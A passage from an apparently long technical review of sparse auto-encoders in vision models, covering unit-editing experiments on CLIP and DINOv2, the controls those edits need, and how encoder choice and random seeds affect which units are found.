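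Nakka ranked the units twice, by their average activation on images with the finding and on images without it. In several of the tests, keeping only the top ten from each ranking almost restored the classifier's original performance, while zeroing more than ten caused a sharp drop. So a small group of units can carry most of the information needed for the classification. But the ranking favours units that are highly active in general, and removing those distorts the activation vector more than removing less active ones. Zeroing a random group of equally active units would show how much of the drop is due to that distortion.

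Nakka also compared boxes drawn around the areas where the units were most active with boxes around the marked lesions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the top ten units averaged 0.11 for calcifications and 0.17 for masses. In the network without the extra training on labels, both averages were 0.03. Training on labels may have made the units more specific to lesions, as Nakka concludes, or the units may fit the network without this training less well because the auto-encoder was trained only on the calcification classifier.

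One of the most active units responded to a patch of background, whether or not the image showed calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the classifier partly relies on irrelevant features. But high activity does not establish reliance, because a unit that is equally active on both kinds of image adds about the same amount to every score, so it does not help to tell them apart. Zeroing only the background unit would have shown whether any diagnosis depended on it.

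## Changing units inside general-purpose vision transformers

Sharma, Flovik and Nakka changed units in networks trained for particular labels. Stevens and colleagues changed them in two general-purpose encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, to which they added their own output layers. They treat a unit's name as a hypothesis. If the name is right, a researcher should be able to predict how changing the unit will change the output.

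One example from Stevens and colleagues starts with a photograph that CLIP, with an output layer for the CUB species, labels as a blue jay. The researcher selects patches on the bird's wing, and the auto-encoder lists the units most active there, each with the photographs that activate it most. One unit's photographs all show blue feathers. If this unit contributes to the label, lowering it should shift the label towards a similar bird without blue plumage. Lowering it and rerunning the rest of the network changed the label to Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey bird of the same family.

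### The edit step by step

An activation vector x is the sum of the auto-encoder's rebuilt version x̂ and the reconstruction error. Because the decoder only adds up atoms, changing unit k from z_k to z_k′ moves x̂ along that unit's atom, d_k, and in no other direction. The edit has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer and record x.
2. Encode x and read off z_k.
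3. Choose a new value z_k′, which is zero if the aim is to remove the unit.
4. Compute x′ = x + (z_k′ − z_k) d_k.
5. Run the remaining layers on x′ and compare the output with the original.

Step 4 starts from x rather than x̂, so the reconstruction error stays in the vector. Starting from x̂ could change the output simply because the auto-encoder rebuilds the vector imperfectly. In a vision transformer, researchers can apply the edit to one patch vector, a selected region or all the patches.

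Suppose an auto-encoder has b = (1, 1, 1) and two active units, both at 5. The "blue feathers" unit has the atom (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a control unit has the atom (0, 0, 1). The rebuilt vector is (4, 5, 6). If the real vector is (5, 5, 6), the reconstruction error is (1, 0, 0). The blue jay's score is the sum of the first two entries, and the nutcracker's score is 5 plus a fifth of the third entry.

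| Vector passed on | Entries | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 5, 6) | 10 | 6.2 |
| "Blue feathers" set to 0 | (2, 1, 6) | 3 | 6.2 |
| Control unit set to 0 | (5, 5, 1) | 10 | 5.2 |
| "Blue feathers" set to 0, error left out | (1, 1, 6) | 2 | 6.2 |

Both atoms have length 1, so both edits move the vector by a distance of 5. Only the edit to "blue feathers" changes the label, so moving the vector that far is not enough by itself to change it. In the last row, the unit's effect appears one point too large because the reconstruction error is missing.

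### Birds, sand and cars

For the bird experiments, Stevens and colleagues trained their auto-encoder on 100 million activation vectors from layer 11 of CLIP's 12 layers. The output layer reads the class token after layer 12 and labels 79.9% of CUB test photographs correctly. An edit at layer 11 therefore passes through one more layer of CLIP before it reaches the output layer. Their printed examples all lower a unit:

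| Original label | Unit lowered | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the new species resembles the old one but lacks the named feature. This result is more specific than a drop in the score, and the researchers' prediction could have failed. However, closely related species are often a classifier's second choice. If gray kingbird already ranked second, any edit that lowered tropical kingbird's score enough would have produced the same label. Checking the original ranking and lowering other units that were equally active on the same patches would show whether the new label depended on the named feature or only on the lower score. Stevens and colleagues describe their demonstrations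 as qualitative, and the examples do not show how often such predictions succeed.

The second task was segmentation, in which the network labels every patch. The encoder was DINOv2, with an output layer that assigns each patch vector to one of 151 categories. Its regions overlapped the correct ones by an average of 35.1%, well below the best systems but enough for the experiment. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" unit on all patches of a beach photograph, the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while other patches kept their labels. Suppressing a car unit removed both the cars and a van from a street scene, so the name "car" may be too narrow.

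Stevens and colleagues take the lack of side effects as evidence that the units work largely independently. But if suppression means setting a unit to zero, it changes nothing on patches where the unit was already inactive. Much of the selectivity would then come from where the sand unit is active. A harder test would be whether the edit removes only the sand from a patch that also contains something else, such as a towel.

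CLIP and DINOv2 also gave different units. One of CLIP's units responded to photographs of car accidents, to crashed planes and to cartoons of crashes. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not to the Belgian flag, which looks similar to the German one. In DINOv2, several units responded to visual details of accidents, such as crumpled metal, but Stevens and colleagues found none that responded to accidents in every style. They suggest that training on captions led CLIP to group pictures that look different but mean the same thing.

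This is plausible, since a caption can use the word "crash" for both a photograph and a cartoon. But the two encoders also learned from different images, and a missing unit is weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concept, because its auto-encoder may have split a direction for accidents among several units. Training an output layer to recognise accidents from DINOv2's vectors and testing it on cartoons would be a more direct comparison.

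### Switching off a class's units

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, switched off groups of such units across all of ImageNet to find out how much CLIP's classification depends on them. Their auto-encoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 units and covers the class token and all 196 patch vectors at CLIP's layer 11. They used CLIP without an added output layer, since it can classify an image by comparing the image's vector with vectors for captions that name each class and choosing the closest.

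For each class, Lim and colleagues ranked the units by the number of patches on which they were active. They then replaced CLIP's activation vectors with decoded ones, switching off some of the units. Accuracy was 68.25% with the original vectors, 64.82% with all units on, and 0.1% with all units off, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Switching off the top units for a class sharply reduced accuracy, but switching off the same number of random units, or of units common across all classes, made little difference.

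Random units are a weak control because most of the 49,152 units are inactive on any one image, so switching off a few usually changes nothing. The units common to all classes are a better control because they are active, and removing them also did little harm. This supports the view that the class-specific units carry information that CLIP's last layer passes on.

Results from keeping only a class's top units are harder to interpret because the procedure seems to give each image the mask for its true class, which provides the network with a hint about the answer. Lim and colleagues also mention adding the reconstruction error back, but they seem to have left it out of this test. With it, accuracy with all units on would have stayed at 68.25%, and the reported figure is lower.

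### What changes when CLIP learns a task

Lim and colleagues then studied what happens inside CLIP when it is adapted to a new task. They used MaPLe, a method that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few learned vectors to the inputs of its image and text encoders. Adaptation might activate new units for a class or change how the same units connect to classes. They compared the most active units for each class before and after adaptation on 11 datasets. The table gives average counts per class for five of these datasets, using the classes on which MaPLe was trained.

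| Dataset | Units high before and after | High before only | High after only | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88% | 73.80% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.72% | 31.19% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12% | 75.17% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61% | 73.07% |

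On the flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points while the leading units hardly changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly creates new links between existing units and classes. EuroSAT is the main exception, perhaps because satellite images differ so much from ordinary photographs. Accuracy on flower species left out of MaPLe's training fell slightly, from 69.26% to 68.41%. This also fits Lim and colleagues' conclusion, because a general improvement in how CLIP represents flowers would probably have helped with those species too.

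Part of this result follows from the method, because MaPLe also changes the text encoder, which changes the class vectors that CLIP compares with each image. The link between a unit and a class can therefore change even if the image encoder behaves as before.

PatchSAE learned its units from CLIP before adaptation, which limits what it can detect. If MaPLe created a new direction, PatchSAE could only represent it with old units or leave it in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues repeated the masking experiment with auto-encoders trained on the adapted network, and took the results to support using one auto-encoder for both the original and adapted networks. The results show that the old units still matter after adaptation, but searching for new ones would require comparing the two dictionaries.

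### Units that are active away from the object

An output layer that computes plain weighted sums allows a more exact calculation. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an auto-encoder with 32,000 units on DINOv2, allowing an average of eight active units per vector. If w_c is the list of weights that the output layer uses for class c, then the importance of unit k for that class is

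importance = average of z_k × (d_k · w_c)

A unit with an average activation of 0.5 and an alignment of 3 between its atom and the class weights has an importance of 1.5. Setting the unit to zero with the edit described above also lowers the class score by 1.5 on average, because no other layer comes between the unit and the score. The formula covers only what the auto-encoder reconstructs, which was a little over 88% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors.

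A unit can be important in this sense without helping to tell classes apart. Fel and colleagues found three units that were active across the entire dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Such units can have high importance even if they add about the same amount every time, like the background unit in Nakka's mammograms.

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important units was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" units. Although they are active on the background, they turn off when the animal is masked out of the picture. A heat map of such a unit would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on grass or carpet. A test that masks the region where a unit is active, like the one in *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), would hide the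 background and leave the animal in view.

Fel and colleagues interpret an Elsewhere unit as a kind of negation, meaning "the rabbit is in this image, but not in this patch". The masking test shows that the unit depends on the rabbit, which supports the first part of this reading, but it is less certain that the unit represents "not in this patch". Background patches have little detail to record, so DINOv2 may use them to store information about the whole image, while the patches on the rabbit record its ears and fur. In that case, the unit would be inactive on the rabbit without representing a negation.

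### Patch-level and image-level evidence

*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides independent evidence that transformers use some patch vectors this way. It reports that some patches lose their local content when the model reuses them to store global information, which harms tasks such as segmentation. The DINOv2 version that Fel and colleagues studied has four extra vectors, called registers, that don't correspond to any place in the image. Hundreds of units were active only on registers, and those that the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur. Only one unit was active solely on the class token.

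Where a unit is active is therefore a poor guide to how much of the image it draws on. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) proposed a way to measure this "information scope" in CLIP. The method takes two overlapping crops of an image, one shifted by a single patch down and to the right, so that most patches contain identical pixels in both. It then compares the unit's activation maps on the shared patches. The score is the average distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared area. It is calculated on the five images that activate the unit most. In a grid 14 patches wide, the shared area is 13 by 13, with a diagonal of about 18.4. If all the activation moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5 and the score is 0.27.

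A unit that responds to a dog's fur should stay on the fur between crops and score near zero, while one that represents "dog" for the whole image may move to another patch, because its location has little to do with what that patch contains. Ro and colleagues first saw this movement in CLIP's outlier patches, which have unusually large vectors and had been linked to global information in earlier research. In one CLIP model, the class token's attention to outlier patches moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths between crops, compared with 2.5 for other patches.

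Most units had low scores, with separate peaks at high scores. When Ro and colleagues removed each group from CLIP's vectors, they found that the low-scoring units mainly carried fine spatial detail, while the high-scoring units mainly carried information about the whole scene. But the score measures whether a unit stays in place, which is not quite the same as whether its evidence is local. An Elsewhere unit that covers the whole background would barely move when the crop shifts by one patch, so it would count as local even though it depends on a rabbit in another part of the picture.

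Image encoders may differ greatly in how well a unit's most active patch matches the location of the object it represents. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected several image encoders to a language model and examined its units. For units whose labels named an object in the image, they checked whether the most active patch lay inside the box around that object. It did in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2 but only 20.1% with CLIP. These figures also depend on the language model. CLIP did better with larger ones but stayed well behind DINOv2. The gap is a reason to be cautious about describing an edit to a CLIP patch as a change to the object shown there.

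Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, used separate auto-encoders for CLIP's patches, with 8,192 units, and for its image vector, with 2,048. A table of learned weights, the "bridge", predicts each image-level unit from a few patch-level ones, so "bird" might be predicted from "wing" and "head". They compared these links with the parts listed for 11 categories of object, and found that the bridge recovered 67.5% of the correct links. This rose to 88.9% after they trained the patch-level units further to predict the image-level ones, so some of the part-whole structure comes from that extra training.

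### What a successful edit establishes

Benou and Riklin Raviv also ran the most systematic controls among these studies. They took the unit that best matched an object part, suppressed it inside that part's outline, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. For "snake body", the average fall reached 16.7 percentage points. Suppressing the same unit outside the outline had a much smaller effect, and suppressing random units had almost none. But the edits passed through the learned bridge to a new classifier built on the image-level units, so they test that classifier rather than CLIP's own later layers.

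As with PatchSAE, the random units are a weak control, since on average only 12 of the 8,192 patch-level units are active on a patch. Random directions are also a weak control, but for a different reason. In 768 dimensions, the average absolute cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is about 0.03, so an edit along a random direction will usually have little effect on a particular class score. Almost any direction related to the image's content will have a larger effect. The fairest comparison is with other units that are just as active on the same patches, changed by the same amount.

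An edit can pass this test even if the network does not treat the direction as one concept. Suppose a network has separate directions for blue feathers, (1, 0), and for a crest, (0, 1), and adds the two to get its blue jay score. If nearly every blue bird in the auto-encoder's training images also has a crest, the auto-encoder may learn a single unit with the atom (0.71, 0.71). For a jay at (5, 5), removing this unit lowers the score from 10 to about 0. A researcher who had named the unit "blue feathers" would see the drop they predicted, although half of it came from removing the crest. Trying the edit on blue birds without crests would reveal the mistake.

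Raising a unit's activation gives weaker evidence of how the classifier normally uses that unit than removing it does. An active unit already contributes to the vector that the later layers receive, so removing it tests what those layers do without that contribution. Raising an inactive unit tests only how they respond to a signal that the image did not produce. In one of Benou and Riklin Raviv's examples, the classifier mistook a bicycle's water bottle for a disk brake, and raising a "flask" unit on the bottle corrected the label. The edit changed the output, but a weak flask signal may not have caused the original mistake.

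Large changes can also produce vectors unlike any that occur in the network in practice. Fel and colleagues found that a straight line between two of DINOv2's real patch vectors quickly moves away from other real vectors, while a path of short steps between neighbouring vectors stays close to them. They propose that DINOv2 represents a concept as a region around typical examples, rather than as a direction one can follow indefinitely. If so, strengthening a "rabbit" unit would help only until the vector reached the rabbit region, and strengthening it further would move the vector out again. They call their evidence preliminary, and other kinds of geometry could produce the same pattern.

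Setting a unit to zero avoids extreme activations, but it can still create an unusual combination, such as a vector with everything typical of a blue jay except the blue. Changing the unit in small steps helps detect such problems. In the snake experiment and others like it, the predicted probability fell steadily as suppression increased from 20% to 100%. If the output had changed only at full suppression, the edit might simply have damaged the vector. Researchers could also measure how far each edited vector lies from the nearest real ones.

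An edit that has no effect is just as difficult to interpret. By layer 11, the class token may already have gathered the relevant information from the patches, so removing a unit from the patches is too late to change the prediction. Other units may also carry the same evidence, as Sharma suspected with the aircraft. Repeating the edit at an earlier layer, or on the class token as well, would help distinguish these cases from a unit that the network does not use.

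## How the choice of auto-encoder shapes the units

An edit tests a direction that an auto-encoder has already found. Another auto-encoder trained on the same layer may find different directions, and several of those could pass the same test. Comparing sparse auto-encoders with older methods of finding directions helps show where the directions come from.

### Four ways to factor the same numbers

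Suppose a researcher runs many images through a classifier and stacks the activation vectors as the rows of a table, A. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods for finding concepts in such a table all approximate it as the product of two others:

A ≈ UV

Each row of V is an atom, and each row of U is the code for one image. Every method tries to make the squared difference between A and UV small. They differ in what they allow U and V to be:

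- K-means clustering allows one active entry per code, always equal to 1, so it replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be at right angles to each other.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either table, so it can add parts together but never subtract them.
- A sparse auto-encoder limits the number of active entries and computes each code with its encoder.

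K-means assigns each vector to a single cluster, so it cannot represent a photograph as a beak plus a wing. PCA finds directions in which the vectors vary, so it may miss a dog's head if every image in the collection shows one. Its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, even for a layer where the ReLU has removed them all.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the last layer of three classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. To test repeatability, they applied each method to different subsets of the images, paired the resulting atoms and measured how much the atoms in each pair differed. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. Lower values are better for the error and the difference between subsets.

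| Method | Relative error | Share of zeros in the code | Difference between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The order was the same in the other two classifiers. PCA provably has the lowest error for a given number of atoms, but its atoms changed most between subsets. Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise. Their framework includes sparse auto-encoders, but they did not measure them in this comparison.

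### Two features that often occur together

A small example shows how a constraint can determine the units. Three images give the activation vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and an auto-encoder has two units. Both dictionaries below rebuild all three vectors exactly.

| Vector | Code with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code with atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
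| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active entries in total | 5 | 4 |

A penalty on the number of active entries favours the dictionary with (1, 1), and so does an L1 penalty. If all atoms have length 1, as is usual, the entries add up to 6 with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and to about 4.8 with the other pair.

Sparsity can therefore merge two features, as in the earlier blue jay example of feathers and a crest. Suppose the first neuron here stores red plumage, the second stores a crest, and every crested bird in the photographs is red. The sparser dictionary then has a unit for "red with a crest", even if later layers use the two features separately. A different classifier might store "red with a crest" as one feature and produce the same three vectors. The auto-encoder would learn the same units for both classifiers.

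The older methods give different results. PCA subtracts the average vector and finds the atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which roughly mean "how much of both" and "more red than crest". NMF could return either dictionary in the table, since neither contains a negative number. K-means with two clusters has a tie, because (1, 1) can be grouped with either of the other vectors with the same error.

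A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. With a third unit, the sparsest solution gives each vector its own atom and needs only three active entries, so (2, 1) also becomes a concept. More varied images can help, because a crested bird that isn't red would give the vector (0, 1), which the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) cannot rebuild without a negative entry. But if such birds are rare, rebuilding them badly adds little to the training loss compared with how much the merged unit lowers it on all the other images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction loss can reliably separate them without additional assumptions.

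### Which concepts an encoder can isolate

The encoder's rule also limits the shape of the region of activation space in which a unit is active, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Projecting Assumptions*. For a unit to stand for exactly one concept, this region has to contain the concept's activation vectors and no others.

A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed value, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Using either one therefore assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. Suppose faint, moderate and strong stripes give vectors of length 1, 2 and 3 in the same direction. A ReLU unit can respond to strong stripes only, or to moderate and strong ones, but not to moderate stripes alone.

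A TopK unit's region also depends on the other units, because only the k units with the largest activations stay active. Hindupur and colleagues show that the region is made up of pyramids, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of units for every vector, so it assumes that all concepts are equally complex. Hindupur and colleagues did not test BatchTopK, which lets this number vary between vectors.

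A test of these predictions used artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. In two dimensions, some clusters were so close to the origin that no flat boundary could isolate them. Each unit was scored with F1, which is 1 if the unit is active on all of a concept's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most about 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK units did only moderately well on both.

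In a second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK rebuilt a cluster with less than 20% error only when k was larger than the number of directions it varied in. ReLU and JumpReLU used more units for clusters that varied in more directions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder called SpaDE for both situations. Each unit has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and the unit is more active the closer the vector is to its prototype. The sparsemax function turns the distances into a code whose entries add up to 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 1.5 and 4, and the scaling factor is 1, the code is (0.75, 0.25, 0). SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test.

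In a test on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, all four types of auto-encoder were trained on DINOv2, with 200 units each. SpaDE's best units matched the classes most closely, with perfect scores for the tench, the English springer, the French horn and the gas pump. Scores for ReLU and JumpReLU varied from class to class.

The experiments are good evidence that different encoders find different units in the same layer, but weaker evidence that SpaDE finds the right ones. SpaDE's encoder assumes that concepts form separate clusters, as the artificial concepts did. In the DINOv2 test, the "concepts" were whole classes, so a perfect unit for "tench" comes close to repeating the label, like Flovik's church unit. SpaDE also had units for fins, snouts and church windows, but Hindupur and colleagues show these as examples without scoring them. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best choice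 in general, and they acknowledge that they considered only concepts that exclude each other, unlike a beak and a wing, which can occur together.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts may not be single directions at all. The orientation of a curve, for example, changes continuously and returns to its starting point, so a layer might store it as a position on a circle. In Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, such curved shapes are called manifolds, and the paper describes three ways in which an auto-encoder can represent one:

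- Capture: a few units span the whole shape, and their activations together give the position on it.
- Shattering: each unit covers its own patch, and few are active at the same time.
- Dilution: many overlapping units are active together, and no small group accounts for the shape.

The sparsity setting affects which of these occurs. Three atoms pointing 120 degrees apart in a plane can rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 with two active units. If the auto-encoder allows only one active unit, the same three atoms leave a squared error of up to 0.75, while 36 atoms, one every 10 degrees, keep it below 0.01. Under the stricter limit, an auto-encoder can therefore reduce its error by cutting the circle into 36 "concepts", although the layer may store only one continuous quantity.

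Bhalla and colleagues tested auto-encoders on artificial mixtures of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The auto-encoders captured the shapes best with about four active units per vector, and more active units led to dilution. The researchers then trained five types of auto-encoder on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and none captured concepts such as colours or days of the week compactly. For calendar years, some units responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

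The work on shattering did not involve image classifiers, but Gorton's curve units look like an example of it. However, InceptionV1's own curve neurons already divide up the circle of orientations.

### Do two runs find the same units?

If the units come mostly from the classifier, training the same auto-encoder twice should give a similar dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this on several vision networks by training each auto-encoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed.

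Two runs can learn the same units in a different order, so the researchers first had to match them. They scaled every atom to length 1 and used a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine:

stability = (1/n) Σ cos(d_i, d′_π(i)), for the best pairing π

Here n is the number of units, d_i is an atom from one run, and d′_π(i) is its partner from the other. Identical dictionaries score 1. The two dictionaries from the plumage example score 0.85, because (1, 0) has an exact partner and the cosine between (0, 1) and (1, 1) is 0.71. The score is high even though one of the two units has changed from "crest" to "red with a crest".

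The table shows the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 units. The last column is 1 minus the cosine between each atom and its most similar real activation vector, averaged over the atoms.

| Method | Variance rebuilt | Stability | Distance from real vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 auto-encoder | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| TopK auto-encoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| JumpReLU auto-encoder | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
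| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal auto-encoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of NMF that also work on layers with negative activations. They are far more stable than the ordinary auto-encoders but reconstruct much less of the layer's activations.

A score of about 0.5 could mean that half of the units survive a new run and the other half are completely new, as Fel and colleagues suggest as a first approximation. Because the score is an average, it could also mean that every unit shifted somewhat. Units that matter for explanations change too. In one run, the second most important unit for "rabbit" had a cosine of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another run. The same problem occurs in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025)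 found that two auto-encoders with 131,000 units, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their units.

### Tying atoms to real activation vectors

The last row of the table is Fel and colleagues' own design. In an ordinary auto-encoder, an atom can point anywhere, including in directions that no real image produces. An archetypal auto-encoder requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors is impractical, so they first used k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance away from such an average:

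D = WC + Λ

C contains the cluster centres, W the averaging weights, and Λ the small corrections, whose size has a fixed limit. Each row of D is an atom.

With this change, stability on DINOv2 rose from 0.54 to 0.93, and the atoms were much closer to real vectors. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, at 89.3% of the variance compared with 89.5% for the TopK version. The relaxation helps here because the strict version reconstructs the layer less accurately.

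The atoms also became more alike. The two most similar had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK, and a single direction accounted for about 17% of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7%. (These shares are the reciprocals of the stable ranks Fel and colleagues report, 5.9 and 141.6.) They interpret the low stable rank as a sign that the dictionary is well organised, but it could also mean that the atoms share a large component.

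A stable dictionary could still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues built a test with known answers. They made 12 collections of 2,000 collages. Each collage showed four different objects, such as gems, from a set of between 9 and 20. They passed the collages through a vision network and trained an auto-encoder with as many units as objects in the set. For each object, they looked for the unit and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the collage.

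| Method | Accuracy on DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| K-means | 0.77 |
| TopK auto-encoder | 0.81 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.83 |
| Relaxed archetypal auto-encoder | 0.94 |
| Strict archetypal auto-encoder | 0.95 |

The results were similar for three other networks. The gap is larger than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, which makes 0.81 a modest score. Cluster centres alone don't explain the improvement, since k-means did worst.

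But the test was made easier because the researchers knew the correct number of concepts, which is rare in practice, and set the dictionary size to match. The test is also much smaller than later large-scale attempts to recover planted features, and its random collages break up the co-occurrences that cause trouble in natural photographs.

### The same starting point every time

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) challenge the stability result in *Ablating Archetypes*. They point out that training an archetypal auto-encoder starts with each atom equal to one of the cluster centres. Since all runs use the same centres, their dictionaries are identical before training begins. An ordinary auto-encoder starts from random atoms, so two runs agree only if training brings them to the same solution. Brzozowski and Chung call this convergence "stabilization" and argue that only this kind of agreement is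 evidence about the network.

To test for it, they trained archetypal auto-encoders on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, using different random starting points, and tracked the distance between runs. With the usual shared start, the distance stayed at zero. With random starts, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million activation vectors, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK auto-encoders. The archetypal constraint made the runs converge more slowly.

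Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the score. If all activation vectors share a large average component, atoms built from them point in broadly the same direction, so any two have a high cosine. For cluster centres from DINOv2, the average cosine was 0.30, and subtracting the average activation vector reduced it to zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed this component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code. A shared component would also help explain the low rank of the archetypal dictionary.

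The convergence curves come from one layer of a language model, so the constraint might help more in a vision network. But the DINOv2 experiments also used a shared starting point, so the reported 0.93 cannot establish that the constraint leads separate runs to the same units. This objection doesn't affect the collage results, which don't depend on comparing runs. A fixed start may be adequate for someone who just needs the same dictionary every time.

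### How much instability should count

The simplest explanation for unstable units is that the layer doesn't uniquely determine them. If one run describes a rabbit with a unit that the next run lacks, and both reconstruct the layer equally well, it is hard to argue that the classifier contains exactly that unit.

But the underlying structure may be stable even when the units are not. In the circle example, one run could place its three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both dictionaries rebuild every point exactly, yet the highest cosine between an atom from one and an atom from the other is 0.5. The dictionaries span the same plane but divide it differently. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability seen in practice.

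Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar after training 96 auto-encoders on the language model GPT-2. Many units reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable units barely harmed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Yet as a group, the unstable units covered much the same region of activation space from run to run.

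Some instability may also come from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared auto-encoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activation vectors from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Five million vectors were enough for a reconstruction almost as good, but only 2% of the units closely matched those of the large run, compared with 29% for 50 million vectors. The paper proves that the units will eventually agree as the training data grows, if training finds the best solution and there is only one. More data cannot help if several dictionaries are equally good, as on the circle.

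High stability is also hard to interpret. An auto-encoder whose atoms were fixed in advance, one per neuron, would have a stability of 1 but reveal nothing new. Milder constraints raise the same problem. Brzozowski and Chung's companion paper, *Aligned Training* (2026), constrains each unit's encoder weights so that their dot product with its atom is exactly 1. Independent runs then agree more closely than they do without the constraint. This difference appears early in training, so a shared start is not the cause. But the constraint also leaves fewer possible solutions, which would make runs agree more even if the remaining solutions were no closer to what the network does.

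Repeated runs also cannot reveal a bias that they all share. In the plumage example, every run with the same penalty should produce the unit for "red with a crest", so the unit would be perfectly stable even if the classifier represented the two features separately. A harder test would vary the encoder type, the sparsity level and the mix of photographs as well as the seed. A unit that still appears after all these changes is less likely to be a product of any one choice.

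### Units with names chosen in advance

Some designs impose structure openly by giving units their names before training. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, did this for two image networks, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. For each concept on a list, such as "beard", a vision-language model judges whether the concept is in a photograph and a segmentation model marks where. Training then has three stages:

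1. The encoder learns to predict each concept's presence and location from the hidden layer.
2. A decoder learns to rebuild the layer from these predictions.
3. A further 36 units, without names, learn to rebuild what is left.

Because the named concepts come first, the free units describe only what remains. Ding and colleagues checked the result on photographs of faces, using only facial concepts. They divided the reconstruction error on the background by the error on the face, so a higher ratio means that the named concepts describe the face better relative to the background. At one of ResNet-18's earlier layers, Concept-SAE's ratio was 1.47, compared with 1.02 for a method that learns only whether each concept is present. But Concept-SAE, unlike the other method, learns from marked locations, so the ratio partly measures what it was trained to do, much as location instability did for Zhang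 and colleagues' part-shaped filter loss.

This design is useful for testing whether a layer contains information about beards. If the encoder can predict beards in new photographs, the layer contains that information. But the encoder, like Zhang and colleagues' explainer, may have built the concept itself. A concept missing from the list can appear only among the free units, where a person has to recognise it.

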